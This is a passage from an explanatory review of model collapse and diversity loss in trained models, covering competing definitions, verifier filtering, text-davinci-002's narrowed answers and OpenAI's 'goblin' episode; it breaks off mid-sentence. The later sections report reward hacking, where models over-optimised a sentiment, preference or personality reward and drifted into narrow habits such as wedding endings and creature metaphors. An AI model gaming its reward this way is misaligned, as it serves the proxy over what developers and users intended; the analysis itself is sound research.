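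Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out what an imperfect verifier does in linear regression. The verifier has its own approximate idea of the true coefficients, $\theta_c$, and accepts a synthetic example only if the example lies close enough to what $\theta_c$ predicts. The next model learns only from accepted examples. Without a verifier, each generation equals the last one plus random noise. With one, the rejected examples are mostly those furthest from the verifier's beliefs, so each generation also moves towards $\theta_c$:

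$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \theta_k - \theta_c \rVert^2 \le \rho^{2k}\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \theta_0 - \theta_c \rVert^2 + \text{noise}, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1$$

The noise disappears if the number of accepted examples keeps growing, and the model then converges to the verifier's beliefs, true or not.

Suppose the true value is 0, the verifier's estimate is 0.2, the first model's estimate is −0.8, and each round halves the gap between the model's estimate and the verifier's. The model's estimates are then −0.8, −0.3, −0.05, 0.075, 0.14 and so on, approaching 0.2. The error falls from 0.8 to 0.05 in two rounds, then rises towards 0.2. A developer who stopped after two rounds would conclude that filtered synthetic data improve the model, while one who started with an estimate of 0.1 would see the model get worse from the first round. With a stricter verifier, the estimates converge faster, but still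 to 0.2.

The researchers tested the theory on handwritten digits. They trained a variational autoencoder on only 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. A discriminator trained on 60,000 real images selected the most realistic 10% of the generated images of each digit. The best model reached an FID of 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a model trained directly on all 60,000 images. Without filtering, the images degraded severely, and with weaker discriminators, their quality plateaued early or declined.

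This improvement came partly from the discriminator, which had seen 120 times as many real images as the first generator and passed on some of what it had learned through its selections. The researchers attribute part of the remaining gap to the discriminator too, because it rejected hard-to-generate digits more often than easy ones. A filter that judges each image separately can therefore raise quality while removing rare kinds of images.

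*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) selects data by skill instead. It examines which skills a language model gains or loses when it trains on its own instructions, and uses the results to design the next set of synthetic data. It reports stable improvement on several reasoning datasets.

Yi and colleagues also tested filtering on a language model with 135 million parameters that summarises news articles. In each of 15 rounds, the model wrote summaries of the training articles and then trained on the 12.5% that shared the most words with the human-written references. Its score on new articles rose for several rounds and then levelled off. Without filtering, the score fluctuated around its starting value. Yi and colleagues used greedy decoding, which gives one summary per article, so these scores cannot show whether the range of summaries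 the model could write had narrowed.

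## Eight definitions of model collapse and the disputes they caused

Researchers who train models on the output of earlier models disagree about whether the models collapse, partly because they define collapse differently. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 prominent papers by hand for the definitions each one stated or implied, and found eight in total. Many of the papers never defined the term, and some used several definitions at once. Their paper appeared in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, with a nearly unchanged abstract and a new title, *Position: Multiple Definitions & Unrealistic Assumptions of Model Collapse Distract from Real World Threats*.

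### The definitions applied to one invented result

Three of the definitions depend on population risk, a model's average loss on real data. Tail risk is the same average over rare cases only, and it can rise sharply while population risk hardly changes.

Suppose that 50% of human stories are ghost stories, 49% are romances and 1% are about whaling, and that the first model in a chain reproduces these shares exactly. By the tenth generation, the models write 50.5% ghost stories, 49.4% romances and 0.1% whaling stories, and the shares then stop changing. If the loss depends only on the kind of story, the average loss has risen by about 2%, from 0.742 to 0.756, while the loss on whaling stories has risen by 50%, from 4.6 to 6.9.

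| Definition | Model collapse means that | Has it happened here? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average loss on real data rises catastrophically | No, it rose by 2% |
| 2 | Average loss is at all higher than with real data alone | Yes |
| 3 | Average loss grows without limit over the generations | No, it levelled off |
| 4 | Variety shrinks towards zero | No |
| 5 | Additional data improve the model at a different rate than real data would | Unknown without tests on datasets of several sizes |
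| 6 | Modes of the real data disappear or blur together | Only if whaling is a mode and 0.1% counts as gone |
| 7 | Rare kinds of real data disappear | Yes, nine tenths of the whaling stories have gone |
| 8 | Models produce things that the real data do not support | No |

This chain is stable under definition 3 but has collapsed under definition 7. Definition 1 is the hardest to apply, because researchers often don't say how large a rise counts as catastrophic.

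Schaeffer and colleagues group the definitions into three families. Definitions 1 to 3 concern the loss on real data, 4 and 6 to 8 concern changes in the shape of the distribution, and 5 concerns the value of more data. (Their text also lists 5 in the second family, apparently by mistake.) They equate definition 6 with "mode collapse". Definition 7 is the loss of tails, which some researchers call coverage collapse. Shumailov and colleagues explained in a 2023 footnote that GAN research inspired the term "model collapse", because they expected successive models to end up in a state similar to a GAN's mode collapse. The symptom may be the same, but a GAN can lose modes in a single round of training on real data.

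The definitions also give different results in cases that researchers have worked out mathematically. In a chain of linear regressions where each generation's data replace the old data, the error grows without limit but the variance does not vanish, so definition 3 applies and definition 4 does not. Schaeffer and colleagues judge that this chain collapses under definitions 1, 2, 3 and 5, but only under 2 and 5 if the data accumulate instead.

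Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, proved that the reverse can happen. They considered a bell curve fitted to accumulating data, where each generation adds only the synthetic samples closest to a fixed target. A hospital might do this if it kept only the synthetic records most like those of its own patients. The variance shrinks to zero, but the distance from the original distribution settles at a finite value, so the result meets definition 4 but not definition 3.

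### A change of definition within one paper

Schaeffer and colleagues match what Shumailov and colleagues call early collapse, the loss of tails, to definition 7. They match late collapse to definition 6, because the 2023 version of Shumailov and colleagues' paper said that a model in late collapse entangles different modes. Their quotation omits the closing words, "often with very small variance", which would also match definition 4. The 2024 version no longer mentions entangled modes but still mentions reduced variance, which moved late collapse closer to definition 4.

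The results involve other definitions. The theorem about bell curves concerns a distance that grows without limit, as in definition 3, but in the OPT-125m experiment perplexity levelled off. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these models had not collapsed under definitions 3, 6 or 7. They say Shumailov and colleagues used the word "collapse" because later models wrote text that the first model would never have produced, which is definition 8.

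Schaeffer and colleagues are right about definition 3, but their case on definition 7 is weak. They cite the finding that later models produced more of the text that was probable under the first model. A model that had lost its rare cases would also do this. In the invented example, the tenth model's stories are on average more probable under the first model because fewer of them are about whaling. A stable perplexity doesn't rule out a loss of tails either, since perplexity is an average, and Schaeffer and colleagues themselves warn that averages can hide damage to rare cases.

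Definition 8 is also only part of the basis Shumailov and colleagues gave for claiming collapse. In 2024 they wrote that collapse occurs because low-perplexity text accumulates over the generations. From nine generations, they forecast that this would eventually lead to a single repeated output, which is collapse under definition 4. In the 2023 version they had claimed to detect only "early signs" of collapse in fine-tuned models. The experiment supports that claim better than it supports the forecast.

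Some of the text also looked like a repetition loop, which is a different failure. One ninth-generation sample listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. To rule out repetition as the cause of collapse, Shumailov and colleagues reran the experiment with a repetition penalty of 2.0. Perplexity doubled from the original experiment, and they concluded that the models were at least as susceptible to collapse as before. Suppressing repeats did not prevent collapse, but a strong penalty can damage text by itself, as Lazaridis and colleagues found with computer programs, so the test does not cleanly separate the two problems.

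### Two readings of the same curve

Another dispute concerns the face-generating StyleGAN2 models, whose image error doubled and then levelled off. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) concluded that keeping a fixed set of real photographs only delays an inevitable decline.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued that the same figure better fits the view that accumulating data "avoids model collapse and does not merely delay it". Schaeffer and colleagues trace the disagreement to definitions. Alemohammad and colleagues counted any increase in error as collapse (definition 2), while Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only an increase without limit (definition 3). Schaeffer and Koyejo, two of the analysis's four authors, also co-wrote Gerstgrasser's paper, so they were not neutral in this dispute.

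Their explanation is mostly right but too simple. Alemohammad and colleagues had their own term, Model Autophagy Disorder (MAD). Richard Baraniuk, one of the researchers, called it "more apt" than "model collapse" in Rice University's *Breaking MAD*. They explicitly defined MAD as an expected distance from the real data that grows with each generation. A curve that has levelled off no longer meets that definition either, although one that is still rising slowly does.

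The disagreement is also partly factual. "Delay" and "avoid" imply different outcomes in later generations, and the experiment covered only a few generations. Alemohammad and colleagues also found a fall in recall, which measures how much of the variety in real images the generated ones cover. A stable FID would not show that the generated images had kept this variety.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own experiments raise the same difficulty. They trained variational autoencoders on photographs of celebrities, adding each generation's images to the earlier data. The error kept rising, though much more slowly than when they replaced the data. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories. These models had collapsed under definition 7. The paper's abstract counts them among the cases where accumulation avoids collapse, but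 its results section describes the collapse as slowed.

In *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data*, Alemohammad and others later adopted terms that accommodate both sides. They associated "model collapse" with a distance that grows to infinity and credited Gerstgrasser and colleagues with showing how to mitigate the decline. They also distinguished limiting degradation from preventing it. Under that distinction, the StyleGAN2 curve shows only that degradation was limited.

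### Assumptions about real training, and a forecast

To decide which kinds of collapse are likely, Schaeffer and colleagues give more weight to studies that resemble the pretraining of leading models. They assume five trends:

- Developers use more computing power for each new model.
- They also use more data. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.
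- Data quality improves, because filtering gets better and newer models write better text.
- Synthetic data accumulate alongside real data.
- The share of real data falls, though not necessarily to zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues apply this test to reassuring studies too. Bertrand and colleagues proved that a chain of models can remain stable if, among other conditions, each model starts training from its predecessor's parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues give this result little weight because they know of no leading model trained this way.

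They forecast that average loss will neither rise catastrophically nor grow without limit, which would rule out collapse under definitions 1 and 3. They do expect models to lose rare data and some modes (definitions 6 and 7), but can't say how much or how quickly. Scaling laws may change (definition 5). They make no forecast about invented content, although they note that models trained on hallucinated facts would badly hurt search companies.

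The first part has the best support, because it rests on the results for accumulated data. It is less certain when developers can train only on a fixed-size sample of that data, a case in which Kazdan and colleagues observed gradual degradation. The forecast about rare data is closer to a judgement. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they knew of no work connecting the definitions that don't use average loss to assumptions about how data accumulate.

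Better filtering, their third assumption, could also worsen the loss of rare data. Qiao and colleagues prove that accumulating data does not preserve variety when a filter keeps favouring samples near one target. Higher quality and accumulation are therefore not enough to guarantee variety. The proof doesn't show that filters used by developers of large models will cause this loss, because those developers have broader reference data than a single hospital.

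### The claim of misdirected attention

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that alarm about catastrophic collapse has drawn attention away from a loss of diversity that is already happening. As examples, they quote a *Scientific American* article that called AI-generated text "eventually" poisonous to models even in small quantities, and a *Wall Street Journal* article that compared training on such text to inbreeding. They want researchers to study how models lose rare data and modes under realistic conditions, and how to prevent that loss.

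Their evidence for current diversity loss comes largely from outside the research on recursive training. They cite a study by Murthy, Ullman and Hu on how alignment training affects language models' conceptual diversity, and one by Padmakumar and He that asks whether people who write with language models produce less diverse content. Neither problem requires a chain of models. Keeping old data for the next pretraining run will not be enough to reduce the loss of variety that users see now, because later training can make the model's output less varied again.

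The harm they describe is real, but they don't measure how researchers, journalists or policymakers divide their attention. The quotations show that prominent publications raised the alarm, but they don't show that work on diversity would otherwise have received more time or money. Concern about recursive training could even have helped that work, since Shumailov and colleagues warned from the start that losing improbable events could harm marginalised groups.

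Schaeffer and colleagues concede that their assumptions about training may be wrong, may change, or may neglect settings other than pretraining. They also concede that they may have misclassified some papers and that their eight definitions may be incomplete. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' earlier list of four meanings gives some reason to think so, because it included "collapse to uniformity", which has no clear counterpart among the eight. Finally, they concede that someone could argue for caution even if catastrophe is unlikely, because a flood of poor synthetic text might be hard to reverse. Their forecast of stable average loss does not answer this objection, which is about the harm that would follow if the forecast were wrong.

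### How later papers use the term

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that researchers report a "model collapse profile" that separately describes each way a chain of models gets worse, instead of all adopting one definition. Later work has followed this advice unevenly.

In 2025, Xu and colleagues cited the range of definitions as a reason not to rely on population risk alone, and also tracked the probability that variance disappears. Qiao and colleagues chose definition 4 in a footnote and cited the taxonomy, but their abstract describes collapse as the erosion of tails, and their introduction adds a distance that grows without limit. The choice matters for their own theorem, in which the variance vanishes while the distance stays finite.

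*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) treats repeated rewriting by one fixed model of its own output as distinct from model collapse, because no training takes place. Changes in the text come from the model, the prompt and the decoding settings, and the variety of sentences can even increase. *Context Collapse* uses the term in its title for the decay of a model's context during one long answer, especially in step-by-step reasoning.

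Other papers still combine several definitions. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes model collapse as a slow decline in performance, with forgotten tails as one symptom and "total failure" as the worst outcome. This covers at least definitions 1, 2 and 7. *Model Collapse* (Boutet de Monvel, 2026), an essay on recursion and machine-made images, lists word repetition among the effects of model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues did find many repeated phrases in their generated data, but their use of beam search may have caused the repetition.

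## Two disputed diagnoses, text-davinci-002 and the ChatGPT goblins

Confusion over names can lead people to blame the wrong stage of training. In 2022, researchers blamed RLHF for the narrow answers of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI language model that had not been trained with RLHF. In 2026, commentators attributed ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins to model collapse, although OpenAI had traced them to a faulty reward.

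### What text-davinci-002 did

text-davinci-002 was an instruction-following version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered to programmers. The author of Conjecture's post, who writes as Janus, compared it mostly with davinci, the original GPT-3 base model. To the question "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied nearly every time that there is no one answer, even at temperature 1. Many of the tokens in these replies had a probability above 99%. Similar questions, such as "Are AIs real?", produced almost the same reply, while davinci's answers varied much more.

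Janus first suspected that the model had learned a stock reply to controversial questions from its fine-tuning data. Two other results didn't fit this explanation. One came from a story in the style of the web forum 4chan, narrated by a lawyer working for LaMDA, a Google chatbot. The narrator kept walking out soon after the story began, although the fine-tuning data probably contained few stories like it.

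The other result came from asking the models for a random integer between 0 and 100. davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, slightly favouring 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. With other wordings, text-davinci-002's most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of roughly 10% to 70%. But when the prompt imitated a Python programming session, its probabilities were more even than davinci's. The narrowness therefore depended on the prompt's format and was most common with questions and instructions.

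Janus also edited replies partway through and let the model continue at temperature 0. One edit inserted the claim that some people believe in bugs "because they naively believe mere shadows to be substance". The model continued from this claim but ended word for word as before, saying that it was up to each individual to decide whether bugs are real. Janus needed several more edits to get a different conclusion. Janus called such endings attractors and reported finding none like them in the base model. A test at temperature 0 can't show how many endings the model would produce when sampled, but this one does show that different openings led to the same ending.

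### The correction

The post's original title was "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Later that month, Janus learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. Janus had discussed the model's behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had questioned the assumption. RLHF had seemed a "potentially satisfying explanation" because reinforcement learning is known to reduce entropy.

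OpenAI then published a description of the method, which it called FeedME. It was a form of SFT on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Jan Leike of OpenAI added that the outputs came from a mix of earlier trained models, with very few, if any, from base models.

FeedME and RLHF are more alike than this suggests, because both use human ratings to decide which answers become more common. Suppose a model generates answer $y$ with probability $g(y)$ and labellers give it the top rating with probability $a(y)$. A second model that perfectly learned the selected answers would have the distribution

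$$q(y) \propto g(y)\, a(y)$$

If two replies are equally common at first, but one gets the top rating 80% of the time and the other 20%, the second model produces them in a ratio of 4:1. The optimum of KL-penalised reward training has the same form, with $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ in place of $a(y)$. Selecting answers by rating can therefore narrow a model without reinforcement learning.

The correction therefore rules out RLHF as OpenAI's training method for text-davinci-002, but it doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause. RLHF could also have contributed indirectly if some of the earlier models had been trained with it. *Generative AI mode collapse* describes this kind of inheritance from ChatGPT, in which later models trained on its output imitate its narrowness without going through RLHF themselves.

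A developer misled by the original title might have replaced RLHF with SFT on highly rated answers, which is roughly how OpenAI had made the narrow model.

### A test on a model that did have RLHF

OpenAI later released text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. In March 2023, Arthur Conmy and Beren Millidge compared it with text-davinci-002 and a base model in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. Text-davinci-003 did not favour 97 on Janus's original prompt. Across four prompts for random numbers, two from Janus and two new, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than the other two models'.

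These results have several limits:

- Four prompts are very few, and both of the new ones imitated computer code, one as a Python session and the other as a shell command. Janus had already found that text-davinci-002 gave fairly even answers to a Python prompt, so these two were unlikely to reveal narrowing. Conmy and Millidge acknowledged that the format was unlike an assistant's usual prompts.
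- They first used davinci as the base model. Commenters pointed out that both newer models came from code-davinci-002, and the authors added it to the comparison. Janus's post had the same weakness, although Janus had suspected the error and found that the two base models usually gave similar number predictions.
- The post reports one further prompt on which the base model had the lowest entropy of the three. A later note weakens this result, because text-davinci-002 seemed not to answer that prompt with a number from 0 to 100.

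Conmy and Millidge also reran the lawyer story ten times on davinci, at temperature 0.3. The narrator left in six of the continuations, and three fell into repetition loops. This shows that leaving was a likely continuation for a base model too, so the story is weak evidence that post-training had narrowed text-davinci-002. It doesn't show that davinci was equally narrow when sampled normally, because a temperature of 0.3 turns a 2:1 preference between two tokens into about 10:1.

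They argued that RLHF might even preserve entropy better than SFT, because its KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Whether it does depends on the strength of the penalty, and the optimal distribution can be very narrow at common settings. They also said that the bounds behind the argument might be too loose to matter in practice.

After Conmy and Millidge had written their post, OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4, which showed that RLHF had made the model's probabilities less well calibrated. The two accepted this as a case of RLHF lowering entropy, but they still knew of no strong argument that RLHF should cause more mode collapse than fine-tuning does.

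### Wedding parties and the limits of token entropy

The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the experiment probably measured the wrong thing. In his experience, text-davinci-003 was far narrower than text-davinci-002, which had easily varied its topics and forms. text-davinci-003 kept producing rhyming poems when he asked for unrhymed ones, and he spent an evening trying to get Japanese waka verse from it without getting anything usable.

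He pointed to an anecdote in Conjecture's post. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, told Janus about a GPT model that the company had accidentally over-optimised for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the text ended up describing a wedding party. The transition to the wedding was usually reasonable, but at least once the model ended a story with a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding. Gwern argued that such a model's next-token entropy might look normal, because the events leading up to the wedding could still vary.

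The arithmetic supports him. If each text has one theme, the entropy of the text splits into two parts:

$$H(\text{text}) = H(\text{theme}) + H(\text{text} \mid \text{theme})$$

Suppose a model writes 500-token stories on ten equally likely themes, with an average entropy of 2 nats per token. Each story then has a total entropy of 1,000 nats, of which the choice of theme contributes $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats. If every story became about a wedding party and the variety within each theme stayed the same, the total would fall by only 0.23%. The drop would hardly be visible on a graph of token entropy, even though a reader would notice the repeated theme after a few stories.

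His objection applies much more to stories and poems than to the random numbers, where one token is the entire answer and its entropy is the right measure. Gwern suggested comparing embeddings of whole texts instead. One of the post's authors replied that he had tried this with an OpenAI embedding model but gave up because it placed similar texts far apart. He added, "I wasn't trying to say mode collapse results were wrong!" Later studies, including the one that followed Olmo 3 through post-training, got useful results from embeddings.

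The wedding story is good evidence that optimising a reward can make a model's output extremely narrow, but it is weaker evidence about RLHF. Janus reported it second-hand and from memory, and Christiano said that OpenAI had tested only prompts from fiction. The reward also came from a model of positive sentiment rather than one trained on people's preferences between answers. OpenAI's 2020 work on summarisation is closer to RLHF as now practised, because it did use human preferences. When a model was over-optimised against them, it wrote its summaries to one odd template, with recurring misspellings such as "postponees". Both models had been optimised much further than a developer would intend, so neither shows how much ordinary RLHF narrows a model.

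Janus's observations of near-identical replies to "are bugs real?" and of a preference for 97 still hold, but the lawyer story is now weak evidence. Conmy and Millidge also attributed the preference for 97 to text-davinci-002's fine-tuning. They did not retest the edited replies.

RLHF did not cause text-davinci-002's behaviour, because the model was never trained with it. A few random-number prompts are not enough to show that RLHF doesn't narrow models, and later comparisons of models immediately before and after reward training found that it can. Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 also cannot establish whether SFT or RLHF is worse in general, because the models may have differed in their data as well as their training method.

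### How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

The goblin episode is better documented, because OpenAI could inspect its own rewards and training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear evidence to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in harmless metaphors.

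The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It was concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several optional personalities. The instructions for this personality called for playful language but did not mention goblins. OpenAI reconstructed the following chain:

1. During reinforcement learning, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to favour answers with creature metaphors.
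2. The model used these metaphors more often under the Nerdy instructions.
3. It also used them more often without those instructions, although the reward applied only with them.
4. Some model outputs went into the data for supervised fine-tuning, which could reinforce the habit in later models.

For the first link, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. This is good evidence of a flawed reward, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the words, since answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with another word in otherwise identical answers would have been a more direct test. OpenAI didn't say how large the difference in reward was.

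To measure the spread to other settings, OpenAI tracked the words during training. Their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. In the released models, the change varied much more by personality. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* shows that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin references rose by 3,881.4% under Nerdy, 737.3% under Quirky and 452.9% under Cynical, but hardly changed or fell slightly under Professional and Efficient. The two results are compatible if the instructions for a sober personality suppress a habit that the model acquired in training.

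The least certain link is whether model outputs returned to the training data. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, but did not say how many there were or how many came from earlier models. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Training on earlier models' outputs could explain this. But GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected the model directly.

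### What the percentages leave out

A rise of 175% means the word became 2.75 times as common. OpenAI gave no starting rate, so the word could have gone from 1 in 100,000 answers to 2.75 in 100,000, which users would hardly notice, or from 1 in 100 to 2.75 in 100.

The figures for the Nerdy personality are more informative. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The average number of mentions per response was therefore higher than in all other responses by a factor of

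$$\frac{0.667 / 0.025}{0.333 / 0.975} \approx 78$$

The remaining third of the mentions came from other settings, so withdrawing the personality could not have removed them all.

OpenAI took the concentration as evidence against a general internet trend, which should have spread more evenly. In *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, the blogger andreea called this "reasonable but not enough", because internet culture provides the vocabulary. The two explanations are compatible. Users reported nicknames like "chaos goblin" as early as April 2025, so the reward may have amplified an expression the models already used.

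A small test can easily miss such a habit. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes an informal experiment, run shortly before OpenAI published its explanation, that spent about an hour trying to elicit goblins from five GPT models. When asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. Only two of 50 open-ended answers about fantasy and adventure mentioned goblins. The piece took these results as evidence against an RLHF cause, arguing that a habit from RLHF should have appeared in such tests.

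OpenAI's findings suggested otherwise. The habit appeared mainly in metaphors and playful replies, which one-word questions don't produce. The samples were also small. If 1% of answers to a prompt mention goblins, a sample of ten answers will include no goblins about 90% of the time. The blogger Scott Alexander had guessed that a few RLHF raters liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their preference. He was right that a reward was responsible, but OpenAI did not say whether it came from human raters.

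The ten giraffes illustrate a different problem. Because the answers are all the same, they may be a sign of post-training diversity loss, although nobody compared them with a base model's answers. Counting goblins would not detect this lack of variety, because the answers contain no goblins.

### Testing the label "model collapse"

OpenAI's explanation does not use the term "model collapse", but others soon did. David Gerard headlined his post on the site Pivot to AI "OpenAI ChatGPT goes goblin mode — let none say 'model collapse'", and an online encyclopedia's entry on model collapse includes the episode. A commenter on a web forum argued that the term fit because one personality mentioned goblins, its output accidentally returned to the training data, and eventually every personality mentioned them. A reader of an AI newsletter instead called it mode collapse, and compared the goblins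 to names like Elara that language models overuse in fiction.

| Failure | What the definition requires | Does the episode fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Mode dropping | A GAN omits kinds of example found in its training data | No. ChatGPT's language models are not GANs, and the complaint was about an excess |
| Post-training diversity loss | Answers to a prompt become more alike | Possibly, in the choice of metaphors, but OpenAI published no measurement of this |
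| Repetition loop | One text repeats itself without end | No. The word recurred across separate answers |
| Recursive degradation | Successive models get worse by training on earlier models' output | Only in part. Later models may have inherited the habit through their data |

A word can become conspicuous long before it makes answers much less varied, so whether the goblins reduced variety depends on their starting rate, which OpenAI left out. Suppose a model chooses its metaphors from 100 equally likely images, including goblins. A rise of 175% takes goblins from 1% to 2.75%, and the effective number of images, calculated from collision probability, falls only from 100 to 97. A rise of 3,881% takes goblins to about 40%, and the effective number falls to about 6. But if goblins started at 0.01%, even the larger rise would take them only to 0.4%.

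The case for model collapse rests on model outputs being reused in fine-tuning data. If earlier models wrote the goblin examples in GPT-5.5's data, those examples fit the part of Shumailov and colleagues' definition about polluted training data. The rest of the definition fits poorly. OpenAI reported no general decline in quality and said the habit had not lowered test scores. Early model collapse also removes rare features of the data, but here a rare feature became common.

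Random sampling errors can't easily explain why the word became more common either, because they are just as likely to make a word rarer. A steady rise over several releases suggests that something favoured the word, and OpenAI found a reward that did.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* attributes the habit's spread to other modes to a feedback loop in training. This merges two routes that OpenAI's evidence separates. The habit spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions during reinforcement learning, before any of those answers could reach a later model's fine-tuning data. Only the second route, the reuse of outputs as fine-tuning data, resembles model collapse.

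The goblin-heavy fine-tuning data would count as model collapse under the looser definition in Communications of the ACM's *The Collapse of GPT*, which describes it as what happens when "the training data no longer matches real-world data". But so would almost any dataset that developers have selected to teach a particular style. *AI Cannibalism* goes too far the other way, arguing that model-collapse results don't apply to how language models are really trained, because developers never discard all real data and train only on random model outputs. Some of those results concern mixtures of real and synthetic data. But the point about random outputs is relevant here, because the reward had already made goblins more likely in the outputs that later models may have learned from.

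Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, gave Northeastern Global News a third diagnosis: reward hacking, in which a model finds shortcuts to a high reward. He said OpenAI may have had a rich idea of what "nerdy" means, while the model might "optimize for it in a very narrow way". Reward hacking describes how the episode began better than either kind of collapse does. It is less clear whether this was over-optimisation in the full sense, with quality falling as the reward rose, because OpenAI published no ratings of the affected answers and considered a single goblin harmless.

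### What each diagnosis would have changed

The remedy depends on the diagnosis, as a simplified example shows. Suppose each new model learns from its predecessor's output, and the reward then triples the odds that a goblin appears in an output. If goblins start in 0.1% of outputs, they appear in about 2.6% after three generations. If developers remove the reward but keep the data, the share stops growing but doesn't fall, because each model still learns from its predecessor's goblins.

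Someone who diagnosed model collapse would recommend keeping more human text in the data and removing text written by models. This would weaken the inheritance but leave the reward in place. In the same example, if half of each training set were human text with almost no goblins, their share would still grow by about 50% per generation while it remained small. Removing all model-written examples would stop each model from inheriting the habit from the previous one, but it would also discard useful examples, and each new model would learn the habit again from the reward.

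Someone who diagnosed mode collapse might try to restore variety, for example with a stronger KL penalty, which would limit the effect of the faulty reward without correcting it. A bonus for varied answers could also leave the problem in place, because a model could vary its creatures and still mention them far too often. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal habits.

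Someone who blamed the reward would correct it first. OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured the creatures, and it also filtered training examples that contained creature words. The filter selected examples by content, so it could remove the unwanted metaphors whether a person or a model had written them. It needed care because most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI also changed its released products. It withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking then dropped. The Decoder reported that for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI added an instruction never to mention goblins and several other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant". This suppressed the habit without changing the trained model, and OpenAI published a command that let users remove the instruction. OpenAI's account gives no figures for a model trained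 after both the reward and the data had changed, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the habit.

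## Which remedy works on which failure

OpenAI could remove the reward behind the goblins because it had traced the habit to one stage of training. When nobody knows why a model has lost variety, people often try a remedy made for a different failure. Researchers have measured the results in some of these cases, but in others the likely result can only be inferred from how the remedy works. The simplest case is applying GAN remedies such as packing to ordinary language models, which have no discriminator for them to change.

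### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature reduces many repetition loops, but it may not fix a model that keeps giving the same answer. In a 2022 post, Conjecture tried it on text-davinci-002's stock reply that there is no universal answer. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9 the text soon became incoherent, but it still followed the stock reply's template until the first nonsense word.

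One model can produce both results. Suppose at some step the most likely token has a probability of about 0.999, a sensible alternative has 0.001, and each of 100,000 nonsense tokens has $10^{-10}$.

| Temperature | Favourite word | Sensible alternative | All nonsense tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1.4 | 98.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1.9 | 63.6% | 1.7% | 34.7% |

The alternative starts out ten million times as likely as any single nonsense token, but there are so many nonsense tokens that together they gain far more probability from the flattening. The post also considered removing very likely tokens and rescaling the rest. This would fail as a general fix because some tokens, such as the second half of a word, should be nearly certain.

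More recent measurements agree. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked Olmo-3-7B-Instruct for short sequences of random digits. Every valid sequence is known and should be equally likely, so they could calculate the effect of temperature exactly. Higher temperatures spread probability more evenly over the valid sequences, but invalid output grew faster. The trade-off was worse for four-digit sequences than for two-digit ones.

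They also proved a bound for an idealised model whose token probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next. If such a model almost never produces invalid output, its effective number of valid answers is at most about $2^{-m}$ of the total, where $m$ is the number of steps with more than one valid choice. With ten such steps, that is less than 0.1%. This happens because probabilities that fall steeply enough to exclude invalid tokens also give nearly all the probability to the top-ranked valid token. Real distributions have longer tails, so the bound is more useful for explaining the problem than for predicting its size.

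d'Aliberti and colleagues found that raising the temperature could counter narrowing by bringing out more of the correct solutions to a problem, though this sometimes reduced accuracy. Mixing answers from two separate models also covered more solutions than either model alone, because different models converge on different answers.

### Why flattening tokens does not undo the sharpening of answers

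Raters' bias towards typical text can raise the probability of each whole answer to a power $\gamma$ above 1. Sampling at a temperature of $\gamma$ does not exactly reverse this, because temperature acts on one token at a time.

Suppose a base model opens its stories with a lighthouse 60% of the time and with a city 40% of the time. There is only one lighthouse story, but there are $k$ equally likely city stories. After the sharpening, the odds of a lighthouse are

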